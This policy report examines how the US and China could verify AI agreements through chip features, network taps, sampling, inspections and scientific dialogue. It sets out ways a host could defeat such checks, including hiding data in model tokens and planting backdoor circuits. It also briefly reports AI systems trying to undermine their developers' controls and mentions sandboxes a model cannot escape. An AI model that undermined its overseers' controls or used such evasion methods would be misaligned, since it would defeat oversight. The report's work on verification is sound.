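Many advanced chips already contain features that could help with verification. *Secure boot* allows a chip to run only approved system software. *Confidential computing* encrypts data so that outsiders, including the machine's operator, can't read it, and produces a signed certificate of which program ran. A chip with both could certify that a particular model came from particular code and data. This would be the most direct evidence, because other methods infer a chip's work from outside. If the features worked as intended, the side being checked would reveal almost nothing else.

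Researchers disagree about how far to trust the security features built into chips. Harack and colleagues think these features could be rolled out quickly, since some leading chips already have confidential computing. Baker and colleagues expect capable attackers to break the current versions. They point out that a graduate student with a laptop defeated a certified Intel security module in 2020, and that in 2024 Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own comparable technologies and those of its competitor AMD.

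The sceptics have the stronger case when the two sides are rivals. The host owns the chips and can spend as long as it likes attacking them. Each government would also have to trust the other's manufacturers, with Chinese officials relying on certificates from Nvidia and American officials on certificates from Huawei. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, says that present versions are generally unsuitable for the largest models, whose weights fill several terabytes of memory.

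### Monitoring the data traffic

A network tap copies the data that passes along a cable. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya explains that engineers can add taps to any existing data centre, either where it connects to the outside world or between the machines inside. Taps between the machines give better evidence of what the chips are doing. But according to Baker and colleagues, manufacturers would have to redesign some of the hardware around the chips for taps to capture all the traffic between them.

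*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a gateway for the cluster's outer connection. The gateway hashes everything that enters or leaves and sends only the hashes to the other state. The host could still do secret work inside the cluster, but it would struggle to get the results out without creating a record it could not explain.

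The host might therefore hide the results in ordinary traffic, for example in the timing of data packets or in unused parts of their address labels. The gateway overwrites those parts and releases packets on a fixed schedule. It cannot clean up the model's own answers in the same way. Repeating a calculation on AI chips often gives slightly different results, and a host could use that leeway to hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token, the word or part of a word that a model produces at each step. A data centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could then leak

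*200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second*

At that rate, the host could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is the worst case, in which every chip is fully busy and the host controls every answer. Making the model's answers exactly repeatable would remove the leeway. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, has already published software for this, and so has helped to solve one of the main problems in checking data centres.

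The gateway is also useless if the data centre has another way to communicate, such as a hidden radio, so guards and sensors would have to watch the building. Nobody has built the gateway yet. A software simulation of it handled about 39 million bits per second, while a typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion.

Power meters are cruder but simpler. If a data centre uses more electricity than its declared work needs, it may be running undeclared work. The pattern of use can also help distinguish training a model from running one that is already trained (inference). Such readings reveal few commercial secrets, but a host could cheat by exaggerating the power its honest work requires and using the surplus. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets a target of no more than 10% error in estimating computation from power. In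 a data centre with 100,000 chips, an error of that size could hide the work of 10,000, which is more than the few thousand chips running for months that Baker and colleagues count as large-scale use.

### Re-running a sample of the work

The sealed data centre can check a host's records by repeating some of the work. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way for customers to check an AI provider. The provider divides training or inference into blocks and records the state of the computation at the edges of each, so a checker can repeat any block on its own. The checker confirms that the data matches the recorded hash, then compares the new numbers with the old ones, allowing for small differences between machines.

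Checking everything would take as much computing as the original work, so the checker takes a random sample. If a fraction *f* of the records is false and the checker examines *n* of them,

*chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ*

If 2% of the records are false, checking 150 randomly chosen records gives about a 95% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰) of finding at least one false record. That chance is almost the same for a hundred million records as for a hundred thousand. If only 0.1% are false, 150 checks give a 14% chance, and Cankaya and colleagues calculate that it takes 3,200 checks to raise it to 96%. Even small fractions can matter, since 2% of the work in a data centre with 100,000 chips is the output of 2,000 chips.

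The calculation assumes that the host recorded all its work. If the host ran a secret job without recording it, no sample of the records, however large, would reveal it. Re-running therefore has to be combined with taps, meters or inspections that show whether the records are complete.

It also assumes that a check always detects a false record. Baker and colleagues warn that a host might be able to fake records of a computation it never performed, and that catching such fakes takes further tests. If each check missed a false record half the time, the chance that 150 checks would catch the 2% cheat would fall from 95% to 78%.

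Honest records can also fail a check. If hardware faults spoiled one honest record in 1,000, a round of 150 checks would have a 14% chance of raising at least one false alarm. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya expects an automated system to screen millions of pieces of work a day, so even very rare faults would set off alarms regularly. An agreement would soon collapse if every alarm counted as a violation, but if officials dismissed them all as malfunctions, a side that cheated would always have an excuse. The two sides would need to agree in advance how an unexplained mismatch leads to questions, then closer investigation, and finally a finding of error or bad faith.

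A sample doesn't have to catch every false record to deter cheating. A state that wants to stay undetected has reason to comply if

*chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that cheating is worth 10 units. If the chance of detection is 95%, any penalty above about 10.5 units deters cheating. If the chance is 14%, the penalty has to exceed about 71 units. Weak checks therefore require severe penalties, which rival powers find hard to impose on each other.

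A zero-knowledge proof might one day replace re-running. It shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing anything about the data that went into it, so the host would not have to put its model into a shared facility. Producing one has usually taken many times longer than the computation itself. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a less demanding kind of proof that takes milliseconds rather than minutes, but it covers only inference, not the training runs that would probably concern governments most.

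### Inspectors, employees and spies

Inspectors can confirm things that remote equipment cannot, such as whether every cable passes through a tap. Baker and colleagues would borrow methods from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks nuclear sites to make sure states do not divert material to weapons. The agency compares a building with its plans, even during construction, to rule out hidden rooms, and it installs cameras that show signs of tampering. Krawec (2026) examines such tools individually as possible models for AI in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*.

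Inspectors cannot see what a chip is computing or visit a site they don't know about. The host would send escorts with them, as in nuclear arms control, to limit what they saw beyond what they came to inspect. These inspection techniques are old and ready to use, but few governments would admit a rival's inspectors unless an agreement required it.

Employees may know things that cannot be learned from inspecting the machines. Advanced AI has needed large teams. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its first Gemini models. Under a whistleblower programme, the other state's representatives would meet staff regularly and in person. Staff would see parts of their employer's declaration and could say, in confidence, whether they were true. Interviews could also expose lies when people gave inconsistent accounts. Both methods risk exposing trade secrets, so the two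 sides would have to agree on a narrow list of questions.

Baker and colleagues think these methods could be set up unusually quickly but are unsure how well they would work, because a government could confine a violation to a small, loyal and closely watched group. Keeping the group small is becoming easier. IFP finds that each recent generation of models has taken over more of the research that people used to do, so a secret project may need fewer people. An employee who reported a violation to a rival power could also be charged with espionage, unless the agreement and national law clearly protected such reports.

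Intelligence agencies can check without the host's consent by intercepting messages, recruiting sources, breaking into networks and studying satellite images. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from them. IFP expects they would have to do much of the checking if Washington wanted an agreement before the technical methods were ready. But Harack and colleagues doubt that spying could give reliable, continuous access to the details of every computation in a rival's data centres. A government may also be unable to share its evidence without exposing the source. And the host would struggle to tell whether an agency was checking for violations or stealing models, since both would require the same access.

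### Equipment that both sides can trust

Whoever builds the taps, meters and sealed computers could abuse them. A host could build a tap that hid its violations, and the other state could build one that stole the host's data. Even if they built the equipment together, one side could add what Bucknall and colleagues call a "verification backdoor". For example, its engineers could include a circuit that worked normally in every test but, after a secret signal, replaced the real hashes with hashes of harmless data.

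Baker and colleagues recommend that both sides use the same published design for the devices and keep it as simple as possible. Each side would watch the devices being made, scan them, and take a random sample apart. Harack and colleagues point out that most of these devices do not need the newest chips, so the two countries could make them together in an older type of factory, which would be easier to oversee. Disconnecting the devices from the internet and limiting how much data they can send would make a spying function harder to use.

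These precautions may not be enough for complicated chips. A survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which Cankaya and colleagues cite, concluded that no single technique can assure a buyer that a highly capable adversary has not tampered with a chip. Cankaya and colleagues' gateway therefore contains no processor that both sides have to trust. A passive splitter, which divides the light in an optical fibre, gives the host a copy of every hash that leaves. The host also computes the hashes itself. If the two sets match, it knows that no other data went out with them.

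The gateway also needs random numbers to overwrite the unused parts of packets, and either side could hide a message in those numbers if it chose them alone. Each side's device therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's. The devices then reveal their numbers and combine them, so neither side controls the result.

Open designs let outsiders look for flaws, but they also let a side that wants to cheat build a replica and rehearse an attack in secret. Cankaya proposes using several independent layers of checks. To avoid being caught, the cheating side would have to defeat every layer at once, each time it cheated.

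### Time, cost and readiness

None of the technical methods is mature. IFP estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on them, and it calls that estimate optimistic. The published figures for time and cost are mostly rough guesses or targets.

| Item | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Separate devices, such as taps | Possibly several months of focused work to design, build and install | Harack and colleagues |
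| New security features on chips | Several years before enough chips have them | Harack and colleagues |
| Replacing four million insecure chips | $120 billion, at $30,000 each | Baker and colleagues |
| Demonstration model of the gateway | A small team of engineers for a few months, plus cheaper parts | Cankaya and colleagues |
| Cluster for building and testing prototypes | Perhaps tens of millions of dollars | IFP |
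| Secure data centre | $37–50 million for a trial version, $277–345 million for a large one | RAND, as cited by IFP |
| Complete checking system | Target: under 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors, ideally under 1% | Cankaya |

The estimate of several months is probably too low for a whole country. Baker and colleagues think precise checks might require a tap or sensor for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. Fewer devices would be enough if governments accepted larger errors.

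Two companies are building trial systems. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, describes a pilot that combines taps and re-running on one rack of Nvidia chips. Lucid Computing is fitting its equipment to two servers with eight chips each, to check where they are, how their operator uses them and which model they hold. A government-funded institute will attack Lucid's system without showing the company its plans, and the partners will publish the results even if the system fails. The project is due to take 18 months.

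Both companies have an interest in making verification look achievable, but Lucid says its system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody knows how to scale up from two servers to 100,000 chips. It also cites Amodo's review of the field, which found that most of the work needed to turn laboratory methods into installed systems was behind schedule, and that nobody had begun to test re-running against determined attackers.

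Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but would be able to after five years of serious effort. Little on record since then resembles an effort on that scale. They expected only limited verification of AI in weapons, even after five years, because militaries will not let rivals examine the devices. The agreement on keeping humans in military decisions, which Bessent reported in Shenzhen, would therefore be among the hardest to check.

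### Researching checks and applying them

Joint research on these methods can start before any agreement to use them, as happened with the Joint Verification Experiment. An open-weight model, public data and a few servers that hold no secrets would be enough to begin.

IFP proposes a contest in which each team would receive a small cluster of chips and sign a mock agreement about how to use it. Some prizes would go to teams that broke the agreement without being caught, and others to teams that proved someone else had broken it. The contest is meant for national AI institutes and companies. If an American and a Chinese team took part, each would learn which verification methods the other could defeat, without either government promising anything. IFP also recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures.

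Real checks need an agreement, because the host has to give something up. The two governments would have to agree on which claims to check, what the host must record and for how long, who guards the sealed data centre, and what happens after a mismatch. Until they do, engineers have to guess what to build. Amodo asks governments and companies to say which claims matter most, since some tools can check only one kind of claim.

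Cankaya would record enough to identify every piece of AI work, so that officials could later test it against almost any rule. That would save time if the rules changed, but the host would have to store a complete account of what its AI had done and trust that the sealed facility would never leak it. A narrow check, such as whether a company is running the version of a model that testers examined, would expose far less, and participants in the AViD workshop thought that current methods could probably do this.

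## What can scientists and companies do without their governments?

Only a government can let a rival's inspectors into its data centres, but scientists and companies can do a good deal without such permission. American and Chinese researchers write papers together and sign joint statements about the dangers of AI, and companies in both countries have made similar safety promises. Many participants hope these contacts will also help bring about official agreements, but it is much harder to show that they do.

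### Writing papers together

Researchers in the United States and China write more AI papers together than researchers in any other two countries. The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025) puts the total at more than 46,000 over a decade, using data from Georgetown University. Bucknall and colleagues found that China is also the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, having overtaken Britain in 2017 and stayed ahead through 2022, the last year with complete data.

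These figures make the partnership look closer than it is. Most American papers on AI safety have no foreign co-author, so China has the largest share of a fairly small set of papers. The method also counts a paper with American, Chinese and British authors twice, once for China and once for Britain.

A bigger problem is that the safety data end just after collaboration seems to have peaked. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.4 million AI publications and found that international collaboration peaked from 2017 to 2021. They call the years since a period of "strategic bifurcation". *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, by the Australian think tank ASPI, describes a similar separation in a database covering 74 technologies.

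Researchers in the US and China still collaborate on AI. For *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI*, Will Knight of WIRED analysed 5,290 papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found that 141 involved institutions in both countries. The figure for 2024 was 134 out of 4,497, according to Ben's Bites' *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*. The number of joint papers rose slightly, but their share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%, so the evidence of closer collaboration is weaker than the headline suggests. These counts cover all AI research, so they don't show what happened to joint work on safety.

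Researchers also build on each other's work without meeting. Knight found that 106 papers with Chinese authors relied on Meta's Llama models, and that Alibaba's Qwen appeared in 63 papers with American authors.

### Unofficial dialogues and their statements

The best-known meetings between Chinese and Western AI scientists are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four computer scientists convened the first in 2023: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* describes four meetings, each ending with a joint statement.

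| Meeting | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on AI safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | "Red lines" against AI that can copy or improve itself without human help, seek power, deceive its makers, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks |
| Venice, September 2024 | International agreements on AI emergencies, stronger safety guarantees from developers, and more funding for safety and verification research |
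| Shanghai, July 2025 | Mandatory safety tests and monitoring, red lines that outsiders can verify, and AI that is safe by design |

The Shanghai statement is the most specific about evidence. Its signatories cited cases in which AI systems had already tried to undermine their developers' controls, and wanted an international body to coordinate standards and verification. The organisers planned a fifth meeting for early 2026.

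Chinese companies have sent more senior people than American ones. The head of Zhipu (now Z.ai) and ByteDance's head of research signed the Beijing statement, and a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun signed the Shanghai statement. Sam Bowman of Anthropic, who signed the Venice and Shanghai statements, appears to be the only employee of a leading American developer to have signed any of the four.

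The scientists also seem to have had better access to the Chinese government than to the American one. After the Beijing and Shanghai meetings they presented their statements to senior Chinese officials, and the organisers report that the officials in Beijing were enthusiastic. The Shanghai meeting ended the day before Premier Li Qiang spoke at the opening of the 2025 World AI Conference in the same city, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*. The organisers describe no comparable meeting with American officials.

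Other talks are more private and deal more directly with security. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman draw on seven years in a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security. They discuss the two countries' shared concern about cyberattacks and biological risks made worse by AI. Their dialogue must have begun by about 2019, so it continued through the two years when the governments held no AI talks. Outsiders can't easily judge what such meetings achieve, because participants seldom publish what they said in private.

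### Joint scientific documents

Third countries can also bring the two sides together. Singapore's government organised a scientific meeting in April 2025 that produced the first Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for safety research. Euronews (2025) reports that OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sent representatives and participants came from 11 countries, including the United States and China.

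The second meeting took place on 18 and 19 May 2026, three days after Trump and Xi finished their talks in Beijing. Staff from leading American and Chinese developers, including Google DeepMind and ByteDance, contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. They all took part as individuals, so their employers made no commitments.

This time the group also produced practical guidance on AI agents. It sets out ten principles, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. For each principle, it compares rules in the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union, then describes what developers already do. Engineers in any country could use the guidance without waiting for a treaty.

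The *International AI Safety Report*, which reviews the science of AI risk, has closer ties to governments. The countries at the Bletchley summit commissioned the series, and both the United States and China took part in the first version in 2024. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated someone to an advisory panel. The experts who wrote that edition had full control over its content, according to the report itself (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026).

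The United States refused to back the 2026 edition, while China supported it, according to *Disappointed But Not Surprised*, a newsletter post that criticises the American decision. Researchers at American universities still helped write the report. Scientists can evidently continue when their government withdraws, but their work then has less official weight at home.

### Safety promises and contact between companies

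American and Chinese developers have made safety commitments in parallel. In Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would identify serious risks, which risks they would consider unacceptable, and what they would do if a model posed such a risk. Zhipu signed alongside the leading American developers. Later that year, 17 Chinese companies signed separate commitments, which China's AI Industry Alliance coordinated.

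These promises are coordination rather than collaboration. Each company writes its own framework and judges its own compliance. Rivals can still learn from the frameworks. A Chinese developer can read which dangerous abilities Anthropic tests for, and American developers can use Z.ai's framework in the same way.

Direct contact between the leading American and Chinese laboratories seems to amount to little more than attending the same meetings. No frontier developers from the two countries have announced a joint safety test. Such tests can be difficult to arrange even between two American companies. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI came close to an agreement to stress-test each other's public models but did not conclude it.

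Closer ties could also strengthen a rival's industry, as Microsoft Research Asia did after Bill Gates set up the laboratory in Beijing in 1998. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded 01.AI, a Chinese developer of open models. In 2015 a team at the laboratory, led by Kaiming He, introduced deep residual networks, a design that made it practical to train AI systems with many more layers. Bucknall and colleagues credit the design with greatly advancing the field, and say that American joint ventures in general significantly boosted China's technology industry.

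Microsoft published the design, so American companies could use it too. The gain more specific to China was a group of people who had learned how to run a first-rate laboratory. Hecker thought Chinese weapons scientists wanted to learn much the same thing from Los Alamos. A joint AI safety laboratory would carry this risk even if it never used a secret model, because engineers who learn to test and control advanced systems can take those skills to any employer.

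But the same ties helped create the safety dialogues. Zhang Ya-Qin, one of the four scientists who convened the first one, had run Microsoft Research Asia before becoming president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. A government that blocked the laboratory in 1998 might have slowed a competitor, but would also have lost some of the people who now make the dialogues possible.

### Do unofficial talks lead to official agreements?

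Supporters of the AI dialogues often point to the Pugwash meetings of the Cold War. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits them with influencing several treaties, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Noema's publisher, the Berggruen Institute, helped host the Venice dialogue, so it has some stake in the comparison. To test whether the AI dialogues have similar influence, one could look for a person or an idea that moved from an unofficial meeting into a government's decisions.

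The clearest case is Singapore. Ong Chen Hui, a senior official at the government agency responsible for digital development, signed the Venice statement in September 2024. Seven months later Singapore held its first scientific meeting, and Ong's agency helped run the second. Eight of the 14 members of the steering committee for the 2026 document had signed at least one IDAIS statement. Several of the scientists' ideas also reappear in the document, including clear red lines and hardware that could let states prove they are keeping their commitments. But this case led to a research agenda in a third country, and the agenda states that it is not a policy document.

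Bengio has moved furthest into official bodies. He chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. But he was already one of the most prominent scientists in the field and might well have received both posts without the dialogues.

In China, it is harder to tell who influenced whom. When two staff members of CAICT, the government think tank, signed the Shanghai statement in July 2025, CAICT had already published the commitments by 17 companies. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the Venice signatories urged states to encourage AI safety institutes. Some of China's leading AI thinkers then built one, the China AI Safety and Development Association (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers*, 2025).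 The timing is consistent with the Venice statement having influenced them, but they could have got the idea from Britain and the United States, which already had such institutes.

The evidence that unofficial talks influence governments is weakest for agreements between Washington and Beijing. Xi's call in Shenzhen to keep AI under human control resembles the Shanghai statement, but the Chinese government had used similar words in October 2023, shortly before the first IDAIS meeting. The Lima pledge on nuclear weapons followed an earlier Western one. Unofficial talks may have helped persuade China to accept it, but nobody has published evidence that they did.

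Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods is a somewhat better match. In July 2026, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, proposed "AI safety in parallel", in which the two countries would share limited information about new threats and good ways of detecting dangerous abilities. Bessent described a similar exchange four months later. But a contributor to DigiChina had already suggested a protocol on "best practices" in May, so the idea was circulating widely and the Treasury could have found it elsewhere.

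### Influence, independence and broken promises

The participants may have little influence on either government. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings argues that talks need approval from the top in China, and that even a limited official dialogue matters because it signals that approval. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* argues that American policy has moved from "safety", which implies a shared danger, to "security", which implies an advantage to protect. Scientists who return from a meeting with a plan for shared safety may therefore find few officials in Washington who want it.

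Chinese participants may also be less independent than their titles suggest. CAICT belongs to a ministry, the state backs Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Fu Ying, who signed all three IDAIS statements from 2024 and 2025, is a former vice foreign minister. Americans should therefore be careful about treating what they say as private opinion. These connections do help in getting a message to Beijing, since an independent professor might speak more freely but have nobody to report to.

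The statements also do not bind anyone. In March 2024, Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu, signed the Beijing call for red lines, one of which was against AI that enables cyberattacks. In 2026, Zhipu published GLM-5.3, which can build such attacks on its own. The company was following American companies, which had developed that ability first and had no employees among the statement's signatories.

The Carnegie Endowment's argument for parallel work suggests judging these contacts more by whether each country gets better at making AI safe than by whether the two countries do the same things. Matt Sheehan, who co-directs Carnegie's work on Chinese AI, gives the example of building a sandbox (a closed testing environment) that an advanced model cannot escape. If Chinese engineers learned at a workshop how to build a better one, Americans would be a little safer even if the two governments never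 signed an agreement.

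## What institutions, legal permissions and political conditions are needed?

Engineers can discuss sandboxes at a workshop without permission, but they can't send an unpublished test to a rival country's laboratory or promise that their government will answer a warning. Those steps require an official body with enough staff and authority, and laws that allow them. The two governments also have to stay in contact long enough for the work to produce results, and they have often failed to stay in contact that long.

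### The American side

The Treasury leads the AI talks with Beijing because they grew out of trade negotiations, but it also has a role in testing at home. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, requires it to work with two security agencies to create a classified way of measuring how well AI models can hack. The agencies are the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks.

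The order also asks developers to let the government use their most capable models for up to 30 days before a first group of "trusted partners" receives them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) adds that the director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. So although Bessent can offer Beijing an exchange on testing, he has no obvious authority over the most sensitive results.

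The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly CAISI, is the natural partner for Chinese testers because it leads the US government's unclassified evaluations. It also gets to test some closed models before release. In May, for example, it announced agreements to do so with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). But these agreements are voluntary, and a company that lets American officials examine its model has not agreed to let them tell China about it.

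CAISSI's mandate is also poorly suited to cooperation. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is supposed to look for backdoors in adversaries' systems and help ensure American "dominance" of international standards. None of its listed tasks covers helping an adversary's testers. Its staff would need a clear instruction from above before they shared anything unpublished.

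The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) may also have too few staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Congressman Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish the centre in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

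CAISI's leadership has changed repeatedly. One director lasted days in April 2026. The next, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, according to the news site The Information, cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A Chinese scientist who had got to know the centre's leaders in the spring would have had to build new relationships by the autumn.

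CAISSI has also stopped publishing its research, ABC News reported in November, although NIST released a draft guide to uplift studies that month. Officials finalised the White House's framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Publication is the easiest way to share a method with a rival, so this secrecy hinders cooperation even where nobody intended it to.

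### The Chinese side

He Lifeng, the vice premier who negotiates with Bessent, has political authority, but his responsibilities are economic. Another vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, has overseen science and technology. He Lifeng's colleague at the New York talks was Li Chenggang, a trade negotiator (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Bessent and He Lifeng are thus well matched, but neither is in charge of the testers who would do the technical work.

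Several Chinese ministries share that work. The foreign ministry handles AI diplomacy, the industry ministry supervises the think tank CAICT, and the commerce ministry controls technology exports. The Cyberspace Administration has the most access to models. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public generally has to pass a security assessment and register with the regulator. The American CAISI has no comparable power. But the Chinese assessments are partly about political content, which makes the regulator an awkward partner for American testers.

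In February 2025, China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues describe it as a coalition of existing institutions that mainly represents China abroad. It can connect American visitors with the right experts, but has no known power to make a company provide access to a model for testing. One of its members, Shanghai AI Laboratory, has the engineers to run such tests and has already tested foreign models. But the laboratory also develops its own models, so sharing a test with its evaluators would mean sharing it with an AI developer.

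| Body | Main job | Technical staff | Access to unreleased models | Authority to share with the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Treasury | Leads the talks; shares in classified testing | Few AI testers | Through the classified scheme, if developers agree | Political, but it needs other agencies |
| CAISSI | Unclassified testing | Small expert team, unstable leadership | By voluntary agreement | None stated |
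| He Lifeng's office | Leads the talks | No testers | None known | Political, with approval from the top |
| Chinese ministries | Regulation, diplomacy, export control | Some, mostly in affiliated institutes | By law for public services | Divided among them |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Represents China's safety experts abroad | Its members' staff | Through members at most | Probably limited to published work |
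| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Research, testing and model development | Strong | Its own models; others by consent | Needs its supervisors' approval for sensitive work |

RAND argued in January 2025, just before the association's launch, that Washington didn't need to wait for an official Chinese safety institute because several Chinese organisations already did similar work. That still seems right for discussions among experts, but it applies less well to exchanging unpublished tests, because someone on each side has to authorise the exchange.

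### What the White House accord adds

The companies could fill part of the gap on the American side. On 29 September 2026 six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments. These cover internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

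The incident channel lacks a known group in each company that can establish what an AI agent did and tell Washington quickly. A safety team fills that role. An outside auditor could make test results easier to trust. If OpenAI sent a summary of its tests through Washington to Beijing, an auditor who had watched the tests could confirm that they took place, without a Chinese inspector having to be on site.

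Beijing might not believe an auditor whom OpenAI had chosen and paid. ABC News notes that the administration hasn't said how it will monitor the companies. The published commitments do not appear to let any foreign government see an audit, and China has no matching arrangement. The accord would help the dialogue more if Chinese developers also hired auditors and both sides' auditors agreed on what to check.

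### What American law allows

The Export Administration Regulations, which the US Commerce Department enforces, apply to technical information as well as goods. An engineer can export controlled information by emailing it to Shanghai or by explaining it to a visiting Chinese researcher in Maryland. Lawyers call the second kind of transfer a *deemed export* because the law treats it as an export to the visitor's home country. Permanent residents of the United States are exempt. A joint research team could therefore need licences even if nobody on it crossed a border.

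US export regulations exempt most information that is already public and most basic research that scientists intend to publish. For unpublished material, the need for a licence depends on what it is and who will receive it. Sending an ordinary Chinese university a set of questions about a chatbot's reliability would probably not require one. But sending almost any non-public American technology to an organisation on the Commerce Department's Entity List does. The department added Zhipu, now Z.ai, to the list in January 2025 and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence two months later. CAISI is part of the same department, so Commerce could have to decide whether to grant a licence requested by one of its own offices.

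The two countries' science and technology agreement, first signed in 1979 and renewed for five years in December 2024, offers little help. The US State Department said the new version covers only basic research and does not support critical and emerging technologies, which in US policy include AI. Cooperation on AI safety doesn't legally require the agreement, but officials would have to write new terms on matters it normally settles, such as who owns the results.

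CAISSI's move towards the White House may create another obstacle. Since 2011 the Wolf Amendment, a clause Congress attaches to annual spending laws, has restricted bilateral work with China by NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Kratsios now directs. Recent versions let the office proceed if it first certifies to Congress that the work poses no risk of passing sensitive technology or data to China. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the science office had broken the ban by spending about $3,500 on meetings with Chinese officials. The Justice Department disagreed, arguing that Congress could not restrict the president's diplomacy in this way. If CAISSI's staff now work for Kratsios, lawyers will have to decide whether the clause covers them too.

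### What Chinese law allows

Several overlapping Chinese laws restrict what information can leave the country. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, companies need a government security assessment before they send "important data" abroad. The state secrets law, revised in 2024, also protects "work secrets", unclassified information from government bodies that could do harm if it leaked. A 2023 revision of the counter-espionage law covers documents and data "related to national security and interests". These terms are broad, so a cautious laboratory director would ask for permission even where the law might not require it.

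China's commerce ministry also controls exports of technology. On 16 October 2026 it proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and it does not cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website or API. Most published safety research should therefore be unaffected, but sharing a private testing tool or giving access to an unreleased model's weights might be affected. Until the final list takes effect, exporters have to register such transfers in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

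Both countries thus leave published work largely alone and become much stricter when something is private.

### Sending a test suite to Shanghai

Suppose CAISSI wants Shanghai AI Laboratory to run a suite of hacking tasks on Chinese models and send back the scores. Half the tasks are public, and CAISSI wrote the other half and has kept them private.

| What crosses the border | American permission | Chinese permission |
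|---|---|---|
| Public tasks and open software | A policy decision, but probably no licence | Little beyond the laboratory's own approval |
| Private hacking tasks | Policy decision, security review and probably a licence | Approval to receive and run them |
| An American engineer's advice on using them | The same as for the tasks, if the advice is not public | Approval for the contact |
| Scores for a published Chinese model | None | Probably the laboratory's supervisors |
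| Scores for an unreleased model | None | The developer's consent, secrecy review and perhaps data or export approval |
| A new software flaw found during the tests | Depends on how the Americans use it | Barred, except to the maker of the software |

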